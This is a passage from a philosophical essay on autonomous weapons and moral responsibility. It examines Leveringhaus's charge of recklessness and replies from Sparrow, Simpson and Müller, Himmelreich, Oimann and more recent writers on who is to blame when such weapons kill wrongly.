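Recklessness means knowingly imposing an unreasonable risk of harm on others. Leveringhaus asks how anyone could guarantee that an autonomous tank will not run over a civilian, or that a submarine will not mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. A robot might "learn" that children are threats after a child throws a rock at it. He allows an exception for extremely remote environments. In an earlier chapter, summarised on the University of Surrey page, he predicts that these weapons will reinforce an existing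 tendency to impose excessive risk on non-combatants.

A weapon's unpredictability thus becomes grounds for calling its deployers reckless, whereas Sparrow and Matthias treat it as an excuse. Recklessness requires some awareness of the danger, so the better an army understands that its weapon is unpredictable, the more open it is to the charge. The charge also presupposes that deployers are responsible, because calling a general reckless implies that he has something to answer for. If Leveringhaus's argument about imposing risk failed, this argument would fail too.

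The charge fits his target-centred argument surprisingly well. Civilians have done nothing to make themselves liable to harm, so they can object to being endangered even when the weapon harms nobody.

More reliable machines would weaken this objection, as they weaken the argument about imposing risk. If a machine were highly reliable, Leveringhaus would have to rely on the Argument from Human Agency, which saving enough lives can override.

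Defenders of the weapons reply that soldiers are unpredictable too. Leveringhaus answers that machines cannot replace soldiers one for one, that they are unlikely at present to perform any better, and that an armed system can do far more damage than a single soldier. The last point is unfair because an autonomous tank should be compared with a crewed tank, which can also do a great deal of damage.

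His phrase "with few exceptions" is also open to challenge. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unreliability affects how, when and where armies may use these weapons but doesn't justify a blanket conclusion about them, because reliability depends on who is using the system and in what setting. The risk of a mistake grows with the number of encounters, just as it does with the number of missions. A submarine that occasionally misidentifies a civilian vessel as a warship is far more likely to do so in a busy strait, where it meets 200 civilian vessels, than in a remote ocean, where it meets two. Using it might therefore be reckless in the strait but acceptable in the ocean.

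Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, similarly argues that armies can permissibly deploy some weapons that select and attack targets without human oversight at the time. Leveringhaus concedes the principle by making an exception for remote places. The remaining dispute is about how many real missions qualify, which depends on where armies will fight and how well the weapons work.

### His premises and the weapons of 2025 and 2026

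Leveringhaus assumed in 2022 that a machine could not accurately determine whether a person was a combatant. The weapons in use have mostly not tested this assumption. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, describes lethal autonomous weapons as rapidly approaching operational use and defensive systems, including mines, as the most common type. Systems that shoot down rockets do not need to recognise civilians, and mines are not designed to.

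Leveringhaus also expected armies to show little interest in weapons that target people, since using them would break the rules of war. The Kargu-2 drone that a United Nations panel reported in Libya counts against this forecast. If the report is accurate, someone sent the drone after retreating soldiers before it could reliably distinguish who may be attacked, which would make his charge of recklessness more pressing.

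He went further and wrote that it was hard to see how a machine could ever make this judgement. It is risky to rest an argument on that claim, because artificial intelligence has improved so fast since 2022. The task is harder than recognising a tank, because a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier about to surrender. But if machines come to judge such cases as well as soldiers do, part of the argument that using these weapons is reckless will no longer hold.

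His other factual premise was that control, once given up, is hard to regain. He compares autonomous weapons with landmines and unexploded munitions left behind after a war, though the weapons might remain far readier for combat. Cantrell mentions that some mines go inert after a set number of hours, and an autonomous weapon could have a similar timer. A timer would protect people after the war but would not stop an attack going wrong during it. An operator would need a working link to the weapon to do that, but an enemy can jam the link, and a weapon on a stealthy mission may not have one. The premise therefore still looks sound for weapons with humans out of the loop, but it is weaker for weapons with a human on the loop, which the Pentagon also counts as autonomous.

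### Guterres and the question of a ban

In 2019, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that machines able to take lives without human involvement were "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant and should be prohibited by international law". Leveringhaus wrote the 2022 chapter partly in reply. He suspects that such statements rely on a "yuck factor", a feeling of disgust that is a poor guide to ethics. People may recoil from lab-grown meat, for instance, yet feel nothing about things that are seriously wrong.

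Leveringhaus distinguishes between a repugnant weapon and a repugnant use of one. Programming an autonomous weapon to kill civilians would be repugnant, but so would bombing them from an ordinary aircraft. An autonomous robot that burned its targets to death with a flamethrower would be repugnant because of the flamethrower. He concludes that autonomous weapons are "morally problematic" and "reckless with few exceptions", which is strong criticism but milder than Guterres's verdict.

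Leveringhaus also denies that the law should ban a weapon just because it is repugnant, and he leaves the legal question for another occasion. His caution is reasonable, because a ban needs a workable definition and states willing to keep to it. But states could also have good reason to prohibit a weapon that is not repugnant in itself, if armies would usually use it recklessly and could not be trusted to recognise the exceptions. His conclusion supports much of the case for a ban, though he may not support one himself.

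His later work on these weapons moves from blame to relations between states. *Autonomous weaponry and IR theory*, a chapter he wrote with Amelia Hadfield (Hadfield and Leveringhaus, 2023), applies theories of international relations to how autonomous weapons might affect states' ability and willingness to cooperate. It appears to be his most recent publication on the subject. At talks in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, states gave themselves two years to suggest rules that could be binding or optional (Foulkes, 2026, *Killer robots*, NPR), but made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

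## Replies from other philosophers, up to 2026

Most philosophers who try to close the responsibility gap are answering Sparrow. Critics who discuss Leveringhaus by name, such as Misselhorn and Cantrell, concentrate on his Argument from Human Agency, and his account of responsibility seems to have received no sustained reply. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller thank him for comments but argue against Sparrow. Sparrow cites Leveringhaus in 2016, but on human oversight of the weapons. The philosophers answering Sparrow are still relevant to Leveringhaus because several reach his conclusion with different arguments, and the best objection to them also applies to him.

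### Sharing the blame, or signing for it

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that armies already have a way of assigning responsibility. A military hierarchy divides it among people at different levels and limits what each may decide. If an autonomous weapon operates within that hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors are responsible for what it does. Leveringhaus also looks up the chain of command, but he distinguishes between superiors. He would blame a general who knew that the weapon was unpredictable and approved its use, but not one who had never heard of it, because only the first imposed a risk on civilians.

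Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of Sparrow's argument, including that blaming the programmer is unfair, that punishing the machine is senseless, and that someone must answer for everything done in war. They propose a "blank check", in which a president or general agrees, before any robots go to war, to take the blame and the praise for whatever they do. They argue that picking an officer to blame afterwards would be unfair, but that blaming one who agreed freely, knowing that the robots might behave immorally, would not. A ship's captain already accepts blame on similar terms for what her officers do. If nobody will accept responsibility for the robots, the army should not use them.

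Consent may make the punishment fair to the officer, but it doesn't show that she did anything wrong. A man who volunteers to serve his brother's sentence for burglary didn't commit the burglary, and the victim might well feel cheated. Leveringhaus's deployer is easier to blame because he sent the weapon out, whether or not he signed anything. A signature could still help Leveringhaus in practice by recording who accepted the risk, which is part of what he and Giacca wanted from "design for responsibility".

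### Deaths that are no one's fault

Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that has operated in and around Uganda, abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings the children carried out. The children's limited competence does not excuse the adults, because it is one reason it was wrong to arm the children. Similarly, it is negligent to let a learner driver drive alone. The argument has the same basis as Leveringhaus's argument from risk, but Simpson and Müller apply it to the nearly autonomous machines that he mostly sets aside.

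Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths are no one's fault. Suppose a once-in-300-years storm destroys a bridge and kills people on it, and building a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere. If the engineers, inspectors and drivers all did what they should, nobody is to blame for the deaths. They call the degree of reliability that a system must achieve its "tolerance level". A company selling a malaria drug that makes one patient in 1,000 hallucinate may owe those patients compensation, but it isn't blameworthy if that rate is acceptable. An army might similarly be permitted to use robots that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants.

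Whether using the robots is permitted depends on how they redistribute risk. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1-in-500,000 risk of death, so about 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, leaving 11. The second policy saves more lives, but by endangering a minority for everyone else's benefit.

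Critics say that robots spare one country's soldiers at the expense of another country's civilians. Simpson and Müller compare the robots to a policy that removes a risk for 10 million people and halves it for another 10 million, which benefits people unequally but leaves nobody worse off. They therefore require that robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as the technology allows.

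Leveringhaus's target-centred argument covers only the killing of people who are liable to attack. Simpson and Müller supplement it by explaining how it might be permissible to impose a risk that kills a civilian. Their first condition also offers a way to tell a reasonable risk from a reckless one.

The comparison assumes, however, that the war would happen anyway. If a government goes to war only because robots will do its fighting, the civilians would otherwise have had peace, so the robots have made them less safe. Simpson and Müller call the worry that such weapons make war more likely "serious", but their two conditions do not address it.

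### What Sparrow kept in 2016

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow keeps his 2007 argument but no longer relies on it. He still thinks that a sufficiently complex machine may come between a commander's intention and the killing, which makes it doubtful that we can hold the commander responsible. But he suspects that the argument depends on a "richer and more demanding" idea of autonomy than the one he now uses. He also thinks that at least some of the weapons under development will probably have no agency, so we should arguably regard them as carrying out their commanders' intentions. For those weapons, he has come close to Leveringhaus's view that the machine is an executor.

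His new objection concerns respect. Following Thomas Nagel, he holds that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, which requires some relationship between the killer and the person killed. That relationship is missing if the robot itself does the killing, but if the robot is a tool, the relationship may hold between the commander and the victim, just as it may when an officer fires a cruise missile at coordinates without knowing who is there.

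Sparrow then argues that using such a tool is still disrespectful, because most people regard sending a robot to kill someone as treating him like vermin. Mutilating a corpse is wrong for a similar reason, although the corpse feels nothing. He thinks this argument justifies a ban, but admits that its reliance on convention makes it weaker than critics of the weapons might like. Simpson and Müller had responded to a hint of this argument in Sparrow's 2007 article by predicting that people would get used to robots, as they did to artillery.

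Sparrow also rejects the proposal, for which he cites Leveringhaus and de Greef among others, that a weapon should consult a human when it meets a situation it cannot resolve. He argues that a machine needs the same kind of judgement to recognise a morally difficult case as to decide it. This is a good reason not to let the machine choose when to ask for help, but it is a weaker objection to the "working agreement" that de Greef and Leveringhaus describe, in which the operator specifies in advance which tasks he hands over.

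### Agents, tools and the control of risk

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that Sparrow's idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them is incoherent. He sets out the alternatives in a blog post, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*. If the weapon is a genuine agent, it is responsible in proportion to its autonomy, and it may also have rights, so sending it to fight our wars could wrong it. If it is not an agent, it resembles an office of people following procedures, except that the procedures are in software. Responsibility then falls on the people involved, to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have acted differently. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident.

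Leveringhaus could accept everything Robillard says about weapons that are not agents. But Robillard is too quick to rule out anything between an agent and a tool. A seven-year-old, for example, makes decisions, but we don't hold her responsible for them as we would an adult. The idea of such a machine is coherent, even if Sparrow is wrong that one will ever exist.

The weakest step in Leveringhaus's own argument was from imposing a risk to being responsible for the harm. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers a fuller defence of the commander's responsibility. He grants Sparrow and Matthias that responsibility requires control, and he defines control strictly. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

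1. if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. She did not control that bombing, because in similar situations the drone would have bombed someone else or nobody. But she did control whether the drone was there, and therefore whether anyone in the region risked being bombed. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who uses a machine to kill one of his two captives at random. Nobody would excuse the killer because he didn't control which captive died.

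The killer is easier to condemn than the commander, since he meant someone to die and knew that someone would. Himmelreich therefore adds a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The rescue commander may deserve no blame, but she has to explain her decision and perhaps apologise, which Himmelreich calls being answerable. She would also be blameworthy if she had been negligent or reckless.

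Himmelreich doubts that a military commander could plead ignorance. Everyone knows that weapons and soldiers sometimes hit the wrong people, and armies test new weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. This supports Leveringhaus, but Himmelreich concedes that the commander in his example is responsible for taking the risk and not for the bombing as such.

### Oimann's objection

Oimann argues that many attempts to deny the responsibility gap miss what its defenders mean by it. The defenders use the term narrowly, for cases in which no individual who used the weapon or commanded its use can bear moral responsibility for the outcome. Showing that someone is responsible for something else does not show that there is no gap. A rifle maker is responsible for making a safe rifle, but that does not determine who is responsible for the people a soldier shoots with it.

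Some of the philosophers she criticises say that we can always hold responsible those who risked harm. She doesn't name Leveringhaus, but his argument is similar. He at least focuses on the right people, since the deployers he discusses are users of the weapon. But he still has to show that they are responsible for the deaths and not merely for taking the risk.

His appeal to the state is more open to objection. Oimann objects that compensation settles who pays but cannot satisfy the victims' resentment. She draws on the "retribution gap" that the philosopher John Danaher described in 2016, which a government payment does not close. People tend to look for someone to punish after a serious harm, but as robots take over more tasks, there will more often be nobody suitable to punish.

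Wanting to punish someone doesn't show that anyone deserves it. A family bereaved by a landslide may want to punish someone even though no one is to blame. Oimann notes that Danaher has since argued that we sometimes have reason to welcome responsibility gaps.

Oimann also doubts that commanders know enough to be blamed. A commander trains her soldiers, but other people largely determine how an autonomous weapon behaves, and it is hard to establish how much she knew or should have known about its software. In the main text, Oimann requires some knowledge that an action would cause "a particular bad outcome". In a note, she requires only that the person could foresee that the device was likely to cause a certain kind of outcome. This difference matters for Leveringhaus because his deployers cannot meet the first requirement if it means foreseeing a particular attack, but they can meet the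 second if they use an unreliable weapon often enough that a wrongful attack becomes likely.

### A reasonable risk that goes wrong

In a hypothetical case, a naval captain sends an autonomous submarine to hunt enemy submarines in a remote ocean. According to tests, the chance of a wrongful attack is one in a million per mission. The mission is important, and she has checked that no civilian ships should be in the area. The submarine sinks a research vessel that has strayed off course, killing six scientists.

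Leveringhaus can say that the captain imposed the risk and must explain why. Her government should compensate the families. But she acted reasonably, so she isn't to blame for the deaths, and nobody else seems to be either. This is a responsibility gap in Oimann's sense, and Leveringhaus's argument from risk does not close it.

The case changes if the captain sends the same weapon into a crowded strait after her engineers have told her that it often mistakes ferries for warships. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits a pedestrian, yet we blame him for the death as well as the drinking, because he lost control through a choice he made when sober. Himmelreich mentions this view, known as a tracing theory of responsibility, as another way to escape Sparrow's argument, but he doesn't adopt it. Leveringhaus could adopt it and say that a reckless deployer is to blame for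 the killing, since she knowingly gave up control to a weapon that was likely to kill the wrong people.

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman tries to answer Sparrow using the same narrow sense of responsibility. His example is Steven Green, an American soldier who murdered members of an Iraqi family. The army had overlooked Green's criminal record to enlist him, and before the murders he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that the leaders who kept Green on duty were also to blame, and that their blame did not reduce his.

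But they were to blame for negligence, while Green was to blame for murder. If a machine had taken his place, they would still have been negligent, but there would have been no murderer. Schieman answers that a machine without moral understanding is a sophisticated tool, so the people who gave it the task are responsible for its killings. This is convincing for the machines Leveringhaus has in mind, but less so for Sparrow's bomber, which has reasons of its own.

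In the case of the captain who acted reasonably, Leveringhaus would do best to concede that there is a gap but deny that it makes the weapon wrong to use. Sparrow tolerates blameless accidents unless they are typical of the weapon. He could reply that they are typical of a very reliable autonomous weapon, since nearly all of its few wrongful killings would be such accidents. But the same is true of a very reliable guided missile, which he does not condemn. Human soldiers also cause deaths for which nobody can be held to account, a point Oimann credits to the philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith.

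Leveringhaus would still have to explain why it was permissible to put the scientists at risk, and for that he would need something like Simpson and Müller's account of fair risk.

### New work from 2024 to 2026

In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) tries to show that a lack of responsibility cannot by itself make autonomous weapons impermissible. He imagines countries agreeing to settle their wars by sending only robots to fight in a zone without civilians. He thinks it absurd that Sparrow's argument would still forbid such a war, since nobody would be hurt. But Sparrow requires that someone answer for the deaths in a war, and this war has none, so he may not have to object. Leveringhaus's target-centred argument is a better challenge to Sparrow because it involves a killing.

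Legal scholars have been discussing the related question of who is accountable for mistakes in war. In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo replies to Kevin Jon Heller's 2023 article on how critics of autonomous weapons think about "the human". She rejects the contrast between accurate machines and error-prone humans, and disputes that accountability gaps are inevitable. She argues that a wrongful attack will probably result from a series of linked errors by people and machines, so we should seek accountability for the errors of the whole system. For example, an analyst might mark a school as a barracks, the software might confirm the match, and an operator with ten seconds to decide might let the attack go ahead.

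Under Bo's approach, investigators would examine the analyst as well as the deployer, on whom Leveringhaus concentrates. They might also find that the deployer knew less about the risk than Leveringhaus's argument assumes. If the deployer had no reason to doubt the analyst's map, he didn't knowingly impose the risk that came from it.

*Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that no single actor can definitively be held responsible, because developers, operators and the machine all play a part in the decision. Oimann's survey contains a counterargument to this, that an individual's responsibility does not shrink as more people become involved, and that a group may be responsible even when it is unfair to blame any one member. Dividing the work among many people makes it harder to find out who is to blame, but it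 doesn't show that nobody is to blame.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, the 2026 chapter that blames accountability gaps on institutional choice, takes the opposite view. It places artificial intelligence in a long history of weapons, from artillery to strategic bombing, that have moved soldiers further from the people they kill without changing who is responsible. This explanation fits cases in which an army failed to keep records or test its software. It fits the case of the captain and the research vessel only if the decision to use the weapon at all counts as the institutional choice. The navy would then be responsible for accepting a small risk of killing civilians, and if accepting it was reasonable, there would still be nobody to blame for the six deaths.
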